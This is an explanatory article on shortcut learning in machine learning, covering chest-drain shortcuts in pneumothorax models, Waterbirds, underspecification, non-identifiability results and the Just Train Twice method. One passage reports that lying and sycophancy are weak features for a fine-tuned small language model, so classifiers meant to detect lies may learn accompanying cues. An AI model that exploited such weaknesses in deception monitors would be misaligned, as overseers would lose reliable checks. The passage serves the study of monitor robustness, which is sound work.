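# Detecting shortcut reliance when every available evaluation set shares the shortcut

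## What a shared shortcut is and why accuracy does not reveal it

In machine learning, a shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the available data but is not the feature the designers want the model to use. A model trained to recognise cows in photographs may learn to detect grass, because most photographed cows stand on it, and will then fail on a cow on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects many such failures and argues that they are symptoms of one underlying problem. Developers normally check a model by measuring its accuracy on labelled examples it was not trained on. This exposes a shortcut only if some of those examples break the link between the shortcut and the label. Otherwise, a model that relies on the shortcut gets the same score as one that does the task properly.

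A well-documented example is the detection of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. Air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors commonly treat it with a drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a neural network for detecting pneumothorax in a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. Its AUC on the test set was 0.87. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A radiologist reviewing the network's errors noticed that many of the cases it missed had no drain, and then labelled by hand which pneumothorax cases in the test set had one. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with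 a drain and 0.77 for cases without. The network therefore did worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis, because patients with a drain are already being treated and an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal.

The gap does not by itself prove that the network used the drain, since untreated cases might just be harder to see. *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) offers stronger evidence. Its networks gave higher pneumothorax scores to images with drains, whether or not the patient had the disease, in both the NIH data and a second public collection, CheXpert. It is less certain how often drains accompany the disease. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found drains in 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the NIH test set, while Olesen and colleagues, using other annotators' labels for a sample of NIH cases, report 49.5% for men and 42.8% for women. The size of the effect varies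 too. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six models trained on paired images and text, and five of them did better on images with drains. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained a new classifier on top of the image encoder of one of those five, MedCLIP, and found only a small gap, 0.840 against 0.812.

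Evidence from skin cancer is cleaner because researchers could change the shortcut while holding the disease fixed. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) compared a network's diagnoses on photographs of the same 130 skin lesions with and without violet surgical ink. The network had European approval as a medical device. It correctly identified 84.1% of benign moles without ink but only 45.8% with it. Cropping out the ink raised the figure to 97.2%. A likely cause is that many melanomas in the training images had ink around them. The experiment is a simple stress test, an evaluation of one required behaviour that ordinary accuracy does not measure.

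### Terms and arithmetic

The intended feature is the one the designers want the model to use; for pneumothorax, it is the air around the lung. A counterexample is a case where the shortcut predicts the wrong label, such as a collapsed lung with no drain. A group is a combination of label and shortcut value, and a group label identifies which group an example belongs to. Held-out data are validation and test examples from the same distribution as the training data. Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation, means choosing the model with the lowest average loss, a numerical penalty for wrong answers, on the training data.

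Averages hide small groups. If group g makes up a share p(g) of the test cases and the model's accuracy on it is A(g), then

average accuracy = Σ p(g) · A(g), and worst-group accuracy = min A(g).

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset by pasting photographs of waterbirds mostly onto pictures of water and landbirds mostly onto pictures of land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Standard training gave an average test accuracy of 97.3% but a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. A 40% error rate on a group that makes up 1.2% of the cases lowers the average by less than half a percentage point.

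The extreme case is a model that uses only the shortcut. If there are two possible labels and a fraction e of the test cases are counterexamples, the model is wrong on every counterexample and right on everything else, so its accuracy is 1 − e. At e = 1%, it scores 99% overall and 0% on the counterexamples, but a tester without group labels sees only the 99%. When e = 0, the dataset contains no counterexamples, a condition called complete correlation. The model then gives the same answer as a perfect model on every test case, so no statistic of the predicted labels can tell the two apart, however large the test set is.

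Checking random cases by hand and finding no counterexamples limits how common they can be but does not rule them out. If the true rate is e, the probability of finding none in n cases is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives e ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Finding none in 1,000 scans therefore bounds the rate at about 0.3% with 95% confidence. A hospital that takes 100,000 scans a year could still have 300 counterexamples among them, and a model that uses only the shortcut would get all of them wrong.

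The bound also holds only for the population that the checker sampled. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, pointed out that a drain-detecting model could fail in an emergency department. Patients arrive there before treatment, so nearly every pneumothorax would be a counterexample.

### Where the counterexamples are

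What a developer can do about a shortcut depends on whether counterexamples exist in the available data, and on whether those data have labels.

Sometimes the labelled data contain counterexamples but nothing marks them. The NIH test set was like this until the radiologist annotated it. CheXpert does not come with drain labels either. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) obtained labels for a subset, trained a drain detector on them, ran it over the remaining frontal images and kept only its confident predictions. Such labels make it possible to compute worst-group accuracy, but the detector's mistakes affect the result. Pedersen and colleagues looked at five NIH images that an automatic detector had labelled as free of drains and found a drain in three. Five images are far too few to estimate an error rate, but the finding is a reason not to treat such labels as ground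 truth.

In other cases, the shortcut and the label are completely correlated in the labelled data, but some unlabelled data contain counterexamples. For example, a hospital might have an archive of labelled X-rays in which all patients with a pneumothorax, and no others, have a drain. It might also have new scans from the emergency department that no radiologist has read. A model that detects drains and a model that detects air around the lung would agree on the whole archive but disagree on some of the new scans. We can't compute accuracy on the new scans without labels, but we can observe that the models disagree.

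Finally, the available data may contain no counterexamples. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups trained models to detect the disease from chest X-rays by taking all the positive images from one source and all the negative images from another. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) rebuilt such a dataset from 408 positive images, largely taken from figures in scientific publications, and negative images from the NIH collection. Any systematic difference between the two sources then correlates perfectly with the diagnosis. Such differences include the style of the letters that mark left and right, the arrows drawn on figures, and the position of the patient's shoulders. A developer who has only this dataset can't find a counterexample in it, and removing the letters or adding more images from the same two sources doesn't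 create one. On a second dataset, from Spanish hospitals, the paper's models lost half of their predictive performance.

### How one shortcut gets into every split

Developers usually collect one body of data and divide it at random into training, validation and test sets. Random division makes the held-out data a fair sample of the same distribution, so it also copies any correlation in the whole into each part. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a toy dataset in which stars always appear at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. A small network trained on these pictures easily classified new ones from the same source, but did no better than chance once the shapes appeared in other places. Three rules (shape, location and the number of white pixels) all solve the original test set. Keeping each patient's images within one split, as Zech and colleagues did,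 stops a model from scoring higher by memorising patients, but does not stop it from using a marker that thousands of patients share.

Such markers often come from the collection process. In the data of Zech and colleagues, technicians at different hospitals placed metal tokens differently in the corner of the image, and a network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of test images from the two larger sites. Even within Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, a network separated emergency department scans from ward scans with no errors. The departments used machines from different manufacturers and had different pneumonia rates (32.8% and 41.1%), so the machine alone was a clue to the diagnosis.

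Annotators can also introduce shortcuts. In natural language inference, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Crowdworkers wrote many of the example sentences, and they tended to use words such as "never" and "nobody" when writing contradictions. Sagawa and colleagues describe the resulting correlation between negation and the label "contradiction", which is also present in test sentences written by the same workers.

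A second dataset helps only if whatever produced the correlation is different there. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) separates correlations introduced by sampling from those that already exist in the world. The COVID-19 sources are an example of the first kind, which more careful collection can remove. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that differences in image sharpness and contrast predicted the diagnosis in one public COVID-19 dataset but not in three others that medical professionals had curated. The correlation between chest drains and collapsed lungs is of the second kind. Hospitals everywhere treat a collapsed lung in much the same way, so even a representative sample of hospital X-rays will contain it. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) found that performance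 fell on both CheXpert and the NIH data when images with drains were left out. A developer who trained on one dataset and tested on the other would have called this external validation, even though drains would have helped the model in both.

DeGrave and colleagues found a milder version of the same problem in their own external test. Patient positioning differed between positive and negative cases in the same way in both datasets, so shortcuts may also explain part of the performance that remained at new hospitals.

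### Shortcuts that raise accuracy and shortcuts that only tie

Some shortcuts raise held-out accuracy above what the intended feature alone could achieve. Suppose the intended feature is visible in enough images to give 95% accuracy, and the shortcut gives the wrong answer on 1% of images. The shortcut then scores 99%, so standard training tends to favor it. Zech and colleagues produced this effect deliberately. They assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, each with half its patients from Mount Sinai, half from the NIH, and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. They then tested the model trained on each set on new images from the same two hospitals and on images from a network of hospitals in Indiana.

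| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The internal score rose as the hospital became more predictive of the diagnosis. The Indiana figures are imprecise because that set held only 39 pneumonia cases, but all four unbalanced models did significantly worse there than on internal data. A developer choosing among these models by held-out AUC would have picked the one with the lowest score in Indiana. The natural data, where pneumonia was also far more common at Mount Sinai, contained a clue. A model trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on the pooled test set but only 0.805 and 0.733 on the two hospitals separately. Seeing this gap required knowing which hospital each image came from.

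Other shortcuts only match the accuracy of the intended feature. If the intended feature already determines the label and the shortcut is perfectly correlated with that label, the shortcut adds no information, and a model can use either feature or a mixture without losing accuracy. The training pipeline is then underspecified, meaning that it can return many models that are equally accurate on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. The training process determines which of these models it returns. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a small two-layer network trained to tell whether two binary inputs differ, using data that also contain a simpler, linear shortcut. Its main theorem is that the shortcut inevitably dominates when its correlation with the label is as strong as possible. The proof covers only one simple model, so it doesn't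 establish how a large network will use drains, but it shows that a model can rely more on one feature than another even when both predict the label equally well.

Some formal definitions exclude shortcuts that carry only the same information about the target as the core feature. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) requires a spurious feature to carry information about the target in training that the core feature lacks, and to carry none in deployment. A shortcut that duplicates the core feature's information does not meet the first condition, even though a model that relies on it can fail just as badly.

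### Whether a correlation is spurious depends on the purpose

Researchers often call the link between a shortcut and the label a spurious correlation, but they disagree about what "spurious" means. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, define it for attributes that occur with more than one label in the training set. This definition requires counterexamples, so it excludes complete correlation. Steinmann and colleagues object that a correlation of exactly one can still be spurious, and they are plainly right about shared shortcuts. Otherwise the COVID-19 datasets would count as free of spurious correlations because their confounding was total.

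A deeper objection is that no property of the data makes a feature spurious. Steinmann and colleagues observe that if the task were to classify birds by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird's anatomy the spurious one. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 65 papers and found that very few relied on the causal definition familiar from statistics. Researchers instead objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, did not generalise, would not be used by a human or would cause harm if used. One of these objections can apply to a feature when others do not. A chest drain, for example, generalises well from hospital to hospital, and a radiologist looking at an X-ray would notice it too. Relying on it is a fault in a model that screens emergency patients, but reasonable in a program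 that sorts old scans by diagnosis.

Detection is still useful despite this objection. Experiments on a model can establish that its output depends on the drain. To decide whether that dependence is a defect, somebody has to specify, from outside the data, what the model is for, which patients it will serve and at what stage of their care. Bell and Wang note that researchers typically investigate spuriousness only when a test set exposes a failure. When every test set shares the shortcut, no such failure occurs, so developers have to ask in advance which clues will be missing or misleading in use. For pneumothorax, a radiologist could have named the drain before anyone trained a network.

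## What labelled data alone can and cannot determine

If all patients with a collapsed lung in a hospital archive, and no others, have a chest drain, the labels give no reason to prefer a model that detects air around the lung to one that detects drains. Even thousands of labelled cases in which two features disagree may not show which one is the shortcut. Whether such cases help depends on what else the developer knows or is willing to assume.

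### The near-optimal set

A training pipeline chooses a model f from some class F, such as all networks with a given architecture. The model's risk is its expected loss on new examples (X, Y) from the training distribution:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], where ℓ is the loss on one example.

The near-optimal set at tolerance ε contains every model whose risk is within ε of the lowest risk in the class:

F*(ε) = {f in F : R(f) ≤ R_min + ε}.

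A pipeline is underspecified if it could return many members of the near-optimal set. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, compare it to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations, which has many solutions and no basis for choosing one. According to *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), other researchers call the near-optimal set the Rashomon set, the set of good models or the ε-level set.

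Near-optimal models can differ in their predictions, in the features they rely on, or in both. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) uses the term "decision-basis multiplicity" for differences in the features. On the hospital archive, the air model and the drain model differ only in the features they rely on. Finding every near-optimal model for a neural network architecture is generally intractable, so researchers study the models that their own training runs happen to reach.

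Complete correlation guarantees that the set contains both rules, provided the class can express them. Let c(x) be 1 if the scan shows air around the lung and s(x) be 1 if it shows a drain. Then c(x) = s(x) = y for every case that can occur. If a wrong answer costs 1 and a right answer costs 0, both rules have a risk of exactly zero. So does any other rule that gives the right answer when the features agree, whatever it does when they disagree. With two binary features there are four such rules:

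| Rule | Air but no drain | Drain but no air |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the air | Positive | Negative |
| Follow the drain | Negative | Positive |
| Positive if either is present | Positive | Positive |
| Positive only if both are present | Negative | Negative |

The labelled data contain no cases where the shortcut and the intended feature disagree, so they can't distinguish between rules that differ only on those cases. The number of such rules grows quickly with the number of features. If k binary features all correlate perfectly with the label, the data cover only two of the 2^k possible combinations, and 2^(2^k − 2) rules fit the data perfectly. That is 64 rules for three features and more than a billion for five.

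A few counterexamples may not remove the shortcut rule from the set. If the drain rule is wrong on a fraction e of cases and the best model makes no errors, the drain rule stays in the set whenever e ≤ ε. A developer who treats models within 0.5 percentage points of each other as equally good will therefore keep a shortcut that is wrong on 0.4% of cases.

If a shortcut raises held-out accuracy, the most accurate model has to use it. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure, not underspecification, and suggest surgical ink in photographs of skin lesions as an example. A doctor who marked a lesion may have known things about the patient that the photograph doesn't show, so the ink carries information that no model could get from the lesion alone. Better optimisation then makes the model rely more on the ink.

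### Two processes that produce the same data

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) show in *ZIN* that labelled data can be ambiguous even when the features often disagree. They consider data pooled from several environments, such as hospitals or time periods, with no record of which environment each example came from. A stable feature has the same relation to the label in every environment, while a spurious feature's relation varies. A method that could find the stable feature from the pooled data would find shortcuts without further information.

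Their example has two environments of equal size and two binary features, X1 and X2. In the version with images, X1 is the shape of a handwritten digit and X2 is its colour. Two different processes could have produced the data:

- In the shape process, the label Y matches the shape with probability 0.75 in both environments. The colour matches the label with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.9 in the other, or 0.85 on average. Shape is the stable feature.
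- In the colour process, the label matches the colour with probability 0.85 in both environments. The shape matches the label with probability 0.8 in one and 0.7 in the other, or 0.75 on average. Colour is the stable feature.

Within each environment, the two features match the label independently of each other, so the probabilities multiply. The averages can be multiplied directly because, in each process, one of the two probabilities is constant across environments.

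| Features that match the label | Shape process | Colour process | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.75 × 0.85 | 0.85 × 0.75 | 0.6375 |
| Shape only | 0.75 × 0.15 | 0.15 × 0.75 | 0.1125 |
| Colour only | 0.25 × 0.85 | 0.85 × 0.25 | 0.2125 |
| Neither | 0.25 × 0.15 | 0.15 × 0.25 | 0.0375 |

Both labels are equally common in each row, so the two processes give the same joint distribution of X1, X2 and Y. Even an infinite sample would not be enough to tell them apart. Yet a model that predicts from colour is right under one process and relies on a shortcut under the other.

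Colour and shape disagree in 32.5% of cases, so they are far from perfectly correlated. These disagreements don't show which feature is the intended one, because the label sometimes matches colour and sometimes matches shape. If we knew that the intended feature always matched the label, a single disagreement would rule out the other feature. A record of which environment each case came from would also settle the question. If the label is generated from shape, shape matches it at the same rate in both environments, while the rate for colour changes from 0.8 to 0.9.

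The paper's Theorem 1 generalises the example. Given almost any distribution of inputs and labels that comes from a set of stable and spurious features, there is another process that produces the same distribution but counts some of the spurious features as stable. The proof swaps the roles of the features. By the chain rule of probability, the same joint distribution factors in two ways:

P(Xv) · P(Y | Xv) · P(Xs | Y, Xv) = P(Xs) · P(Y | Xs) · P(Xv | Y, Xs).

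The left side describes a process that draws the stable feature Xv, generates the label from it and then generates the spurious feature Xs. The right side describes a process that starts from Xs. We can simulate each step by passing a random number between 0 and 1 through the inverse of the relevant cumulative distribution, so the reversed process is always valid, though it may be implausible. For example, it is implausible that ink colour determines which digit a person wrote, but we judge that from knowledge about handwriting, which the distribution doesn't contain.

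Lin and colleagues then used a dataset for each process. CMNIST, an existing benchmark of coloured digits, follows the shape process, and their new dataset, MCOLOR, follows the colour process. In each test set, the spurious feature matches the label only 10% of the time. They compared standard training with three other methods. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) tries to learn features for which the same classifier is optimal in every environment, and it requires environment labels. EIIL infers the environments from a first model's behaviour, and LfF gives more weight to examples that are hard for a first model.

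| Method | Environment labels | Test accuracy, CMNIST | Test accuracy, MCOLOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Judged on CMNIST alone, EIIL appears to lose no accuracy by doing without environment labels. On MCOLOR it again relies on the digit's shape, which is now the wrong feature, and scores far below chance. Standard training does well on MCOLOR and badly on CMNIST because it relies on colour, the better predictor in both training sets. Only IRM does well on both, and it uses environment labels, which the other methods lack.

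### Groups that nobody has specified

A developer might give up on finding the stable feature and settle for a model that works acceptably on every group. Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* that this problem is also unsolvable in general when neither the training nor the validation data has group labels. If a model is right on 9,900 of 10,000 cases, someone can define the 100 errors as a group, and the model's accuracy on that group is zero. The same can be done for any imperfect model, so only a perfect model can be guaranteed to work acceptably on every possible group.

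Real groups are rarely this arbitrary, and Jain and colleagues use this by assuming that the groups that matter are "data-isolated", meaning that a model's predictions on them depend on different training examples from its predictions on everything else. Their method estimates how much each training example affects each validation prediction, looks for the validation cases with the most unusual pattern of effects, and removes training examples that hurt performance on those cases. Without any group labels, this raised worst-group accuracy from 57.9% to 81.0% on the Waterbirds images and from 67.2% to 75.0% on MultiNLI, a natural language inference dataset.

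This approach fails for a different reason when the correlation is complete. The argument about arbitrary groups starts from a model's errors, and a shortcut model makes none on a dataset without counterexamples. It would be 100% accurate on every group formed from the hospital archive. The model fails on patients with untreated collapsed lungs, and the archive has none.

### Which rule a network learns

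When several rules fit the data, the training procedure determines which one the network learns. Neural networks tend to rely on the easiest predictive feature and ignore harder ones, which is called simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures this bias on artificial data, where a feature's difficulty is defined as the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. A linear feature needs one piece, while a feature whose positive and negative examples alternate in five bands needs four.

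In one experiment, networks were trained on data with one linear feature and many banded ones, all of which predicted the label perfectly. Each network was then tested with a feature's values shuffled across examples, which destroys the feature's link to the label and so shows whether the network used it. Shuffling the linear feature reduced performance to chance, while shuffling all the banded features together changed nothing, even when there were 249 of them. Networks trained without the linear feature used the banded ones and reached 100% accuracy, so the banded features were not too hard to learn.

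Image networks also relied on the simpler feature. Each picture in the MNIST-CIFAR dataset joins a handwritten 0 to a photograph of a car, or a handwritten 1 to a photograph of a truck. Four standard networks used the digit and ignored the photograph completely, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone. Combining several independently trained networks didn't help on these datasets, because they all used the simple feature. Agreement between training runs is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the intended rule.

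The bias can even lower accuracy on ordinary held-out data. When Shah and colleagues added noise to the linear feature so that it could give at most 95% accuracy, networks still relied on it and ignored banded features that would have given 100%. Common training methods tend to produce this bias, but it is not inevitable. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returns to MNIST-CIFAR, ranks features by a spectral analysis of the network, and uses the top-ranked ones to obtain networks that do respond to the photographs.

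*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties that affect which feature a model uses. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label, and availability is how easily a model can extract it from the input. In their experiments, linear models had little bias toward available features. Adding one layer of nonlinear units produced a clear bias, which was stronger in deeper networks. Size alone can make a feature available. When the colours of a circle and a square both indicated the label and the circle was larger, a standard image network relied too much on the circle, even where the square was the better predictor. This may partly explain why models so often use backgrounds.

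In *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, Li (2026) derives exactly when a linear model switches to the shortcut. The model is a logistic regression with two inputs, the intended feature and the shortcut, and a penalty on large weights. If the intended feature always matches the label and the shortcut only usually does, training gives the shortcut some weight but the intended feature more, so the model classifies every case correctly, including the counterexamples. The theorem excludes the case where the shortcut also always matches the label. The two inputs are then interchangeable in training and get equal weights, so on a counterexample they cancel and the model gives both labels equal probability.

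If the intended feature is noisy, the linear model switches to the shortcut as soon as the shortcut matches the training labels more often than the intended feature does. In one of Li's simulations, the intended feature matches 77.5% of the labels and the shortcut 90%, so with enough training data the model learns the shortcut. Its error rate is 65% on new data where the shortcut matches only 35% of labels, but 15% where the shortcut matches 85%, which is better than the 22.5% the intended feature would give. Whether a learned shortcut does any harm depends on the data the model is later used on, and the training data contain no information about that. Li's threshold also fits the results for standard training on the coloured digits, where colour matches 85% of the labels and shape 75%. The trained networks relied on colour in both datasets.

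More training data can shift the balance, but only if it includes counterexamples. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The total length is K + N · d, where K is the number of bits needed to describe the model, N is the number of training examples, and d is the number of extra bits per label that the model's imperfect predictions cost. A complex intended rule beats a simple shortcut once N exceeds

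(K_intended − K_shortcut) / (d_shortcut − d_intended).

If the intended rule takes 10,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut, and the shortcut wastes 0.1 bits per label, a learner switches from the shortcut to the intended rule at 100,000 examples. If counterexamples are so rare that the shortcut wastes only 0.001 bits per label, the switch comes at 10 million. If the shortcut and the intended rule always agree, the shortcut wastes no bits, and no amount of data produces a switch. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on coloured digits and found a correlation of 0.976 between the predicted and observed switching points. In one case more data did harm, because with enough examples the networks switched from the digit's shape to a set of watermarks that predicted the label better, but only in the training environments.

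In 2026, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight language model, to separate Spanish computer code from English prose, then tested it on English code and Spanish prose. It sorted the new texts by language, not by whether they were code or prose. The researchers repeated this with 663 pairs drawn from 37 features and gave each feature a single strength score, much like a chess rating. For each pair, they used scores fitted to all the other pairs to predict which feature the model would follow, and the prediction was correct for 92.4% of pairs. Language was among the strongest features, while lying, harmful advice and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) were among the weakest. A classifier meant to detect lies is therefore at particular risk of learning something else that accompanies lies in its training examples.

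The strength of a feature also depends on the training method. Feature rankings differed between linear probes (simple classifiers trained on a language model's internal activations) and fine-tuned models. Describing the intended feature in the prompt usually moved a fine-tuned model toward using it but barely affected a probe. An automated system ran most of these experiments without a detailed review of its code, so the general pattern is more reliable than any single figure.

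### How far the impossibility reaches

Lin and colleagues proved that no method can find the stable feature in every dataset without assumptions, but a method can still work where its assumptions are true. EIIL works if its first model relies mostly on the spurious feature. That was true on CMNIST, where colour is both easy to detect and highly predictive, and it may be true of many real shortcuts, given how strong simplicity bias is. But the labelled data can't confirm it. CMNIST and MCOLOR have the same distribution of shape, colour and label, so a developer can't tell from those three quantities that the assumption holds in CMNIST and fails in MCOLOR.

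Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, prove a similar impossibility for graph data, such as molecules, and then look for the weakest assumptions that avoid it. One is that the same feature, whether stable or spurious, has the stronger link to the label in every environment. This assumption alone doesn't seem to resolve the counterexample of Lin and colleagues, although the paper says it does. The spurious feature is stronger in both environments of the shape process, and the stable feature is stronger in both environments of the colour process, so both processes satisfy the assumption. Choosing between them requires knowing which of the two features is stronger or, as in the method that Chen and colleagues propose, relying on an assistant model that picks up the spurious one.

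Even with environment labels, unlimited data may not identify the stable feature if the shortcut behaves the same way in all environments, as Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) show for a linear model in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* For example, adding a second hospital that also drains every collapsed lung may not help. When the environments differ in enough ways, the number of examples needed falls with the square of the difference, so halving the difference quadruples the data required. A few very different hospitals can therefore be more useful than many similar ones. The paper also constructs problems in which the data identify the stable feature but no efficient algorithm can find it, provided an unproved hardness assumption holds.

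### What extra information can break the tie

Rare counterexamples can be enough to distinguish the intended feature from the shortcut if the developer adds an assumption about them. If the intended feature is never wrong, every labelled example where the two disagree is evidence against the shortcut. If the labels are noisy, the developer has to assume which feature the label errors tend to agree with, or which one a simple model will learn first. In the experiments with Qwen3-1.7B, the number of counterexamples in the training data mattered more than their proportion, which suggests that a small number can help even in a very large dataset.

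Group labels are more direct, because they show which examples to compare. Many correction methods need them for at least a representative subset of the data, but *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) observes that they are rarely available in practice. Environment labels and other metadata, such as the time or place of collection, are often easier to obtain. Lin and colleagues' method requires the metadata to meet two conditions. First, once the stable features are known, the metadata must provide no further information about the label. Second, for every spurious feature, there must be some way to split the data by the metadata so that the feature's relation to the label differs between the resulting groups.

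They tested this on photographs of faces, training a model to recognise smiles in data where smiling correlated with gender. Standard training reached 47.6% accuracy on the worst test set. Their method, without gender labels, also reached 47.6% with one other annotation, but 67.3% with seven, such as age, glasses and hair colour. IRM with gender labels reached 75.0%. In a task with satellite data, location worked better as metadata than climate, because climate helps to predict what grows on the land and so breaks the first condition.

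Unlabelled data from elsewhere, such as new scans from an emergency department, can be used to find cases where two near-optimal models disagree, which are the ones worth labelling. One confirmed collapsed lung without a chest drain would rule out the model that relies on drains.

Developers who suspect a particular shortcut can build the missing cases, for instance by adding a drain to a scan of a healthy lung or removing one from a scan of a collapsed lung. This test works even when the shortcut and the label are perfectly correlated in the available data, but it covers only the features that somebody thought of. If an explanation method shows that a diagnosis depends on the drain, a radiologist who knows that drains are used to treat collapsed lungs can also reject the model without seeing it make a mistake.

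## Finding counterexamples through a model's training errors

Rare counterexamples in the training data can show that a model relies on a shortcut, but somebody has to find them first. If 50 of 5,000 scans are unmarked counterexamples, a radiologist who reads 100 at random will find about one. Several methods shorten the search by training a model that is too limited to learn much beyond the easiest feature. If that feature is the shortcut, the model gets most ordinary examples right and many counterexamples wrong, so its training errors are a good place to look. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) describes the usual strategy when group labels are missing, which is to train a biased model, infer the groups from its predictions, and then train a second model using those groups.

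### Why the first model has to be limited

Most of these methods have been tested on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto new backgrounds. Sagawa and colleagues used oceans and lakes for water and forests for land, and gave 95% of the birds of each type the matching background in the training set. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) lists 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. The last two groups are the counterexamples, and they make up 240 (5%) of the 4,795 images.

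Sagawa and colleagues also measured accuracy on the training images. After one pass through the data, a standard network correctly classified only 4 of the 56 waterbirds on land (7.1%), its worst group. With a strong penalty on large weights, it got 20 right. A network trained to convergence with ordinary settings got all 56 right, though its worst-group accuracy on new images was 60.0%. It had memorised the counterexamples, so they no longer appeared among its training errors.

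The shortcut also has to be easier to learn than the task. Nam, Cha and colleagues showed this in *Learning from Failure* (2020) with handwritten digits in ten colours, where the colour matched the digit in 99% of training images. A network trained to name the digit was right on 50.3% of test images in which colour and digit were unrelated, compared with 96.4% for a network trained on such images. When the task was to name the colour, with the digit as the possible shortcut, accuracy was 99.97%. In the digit task, the loss on ordinary examples soon fell to nearly zero, while the loss on counterexamples rose at first and fell later. In the colour task, the two losses were almost the same throughout.

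### Just Train Twice

The simplest version of the idea comes from Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*. Their method, JTT, has four steps:

1. Train a first model with standard training, but stop after T passes through the data.
2. Collect the error set E, which contains every training example that this model gets wrong.
3. Copy each example in E until it appears λ times, and keep one copy of everything else.
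4. Train a new model on the enlarged dataset.

The second model therefore minimises

J(θ) = λ · Σ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ) over examples in E + Σ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ) over all other examples,

where θ stands for the model's weights. Setting λ = 1 gives standard training. As Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, the error set grows towards the whole training set if T is too small and shrinks to nothing if T is too large. On Waterbirds, JTT worked well with T between 40 and 60 and worse outside that range.

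Liu and colleagues used the dataset's group labels to check what the error set contained. For waterbirds on land, recall (the share of the group that the error set contains) was 87.5%, and precision (the share of the error set that belongs to the group) was 19.1%. From these figures we can work out the counts:

waterbirds on land found = 0.875 × 56 = 49

size of the error set = 49 / 0.191 ≈ 257

They also report enrichment, a group's share of the error set divided by its share of the training data, for all four groups. Multiplying a group's enrichment by its training share and by 257, the size of the error set, gives the approximate number of errors from that group.

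| Group | Training images | Share of training data | Enrichment | Images in the error set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 15.92 | 49 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 6.97 | about 68 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 2.40 | about 136 |
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 0.02 | about 4 |

About 117 of the 257 images in the error set are counterexamples, or roughly half of all 240 counterexamples. More than half of the images in the set show waterbirds on water, for which the shortcut gives the right answer.

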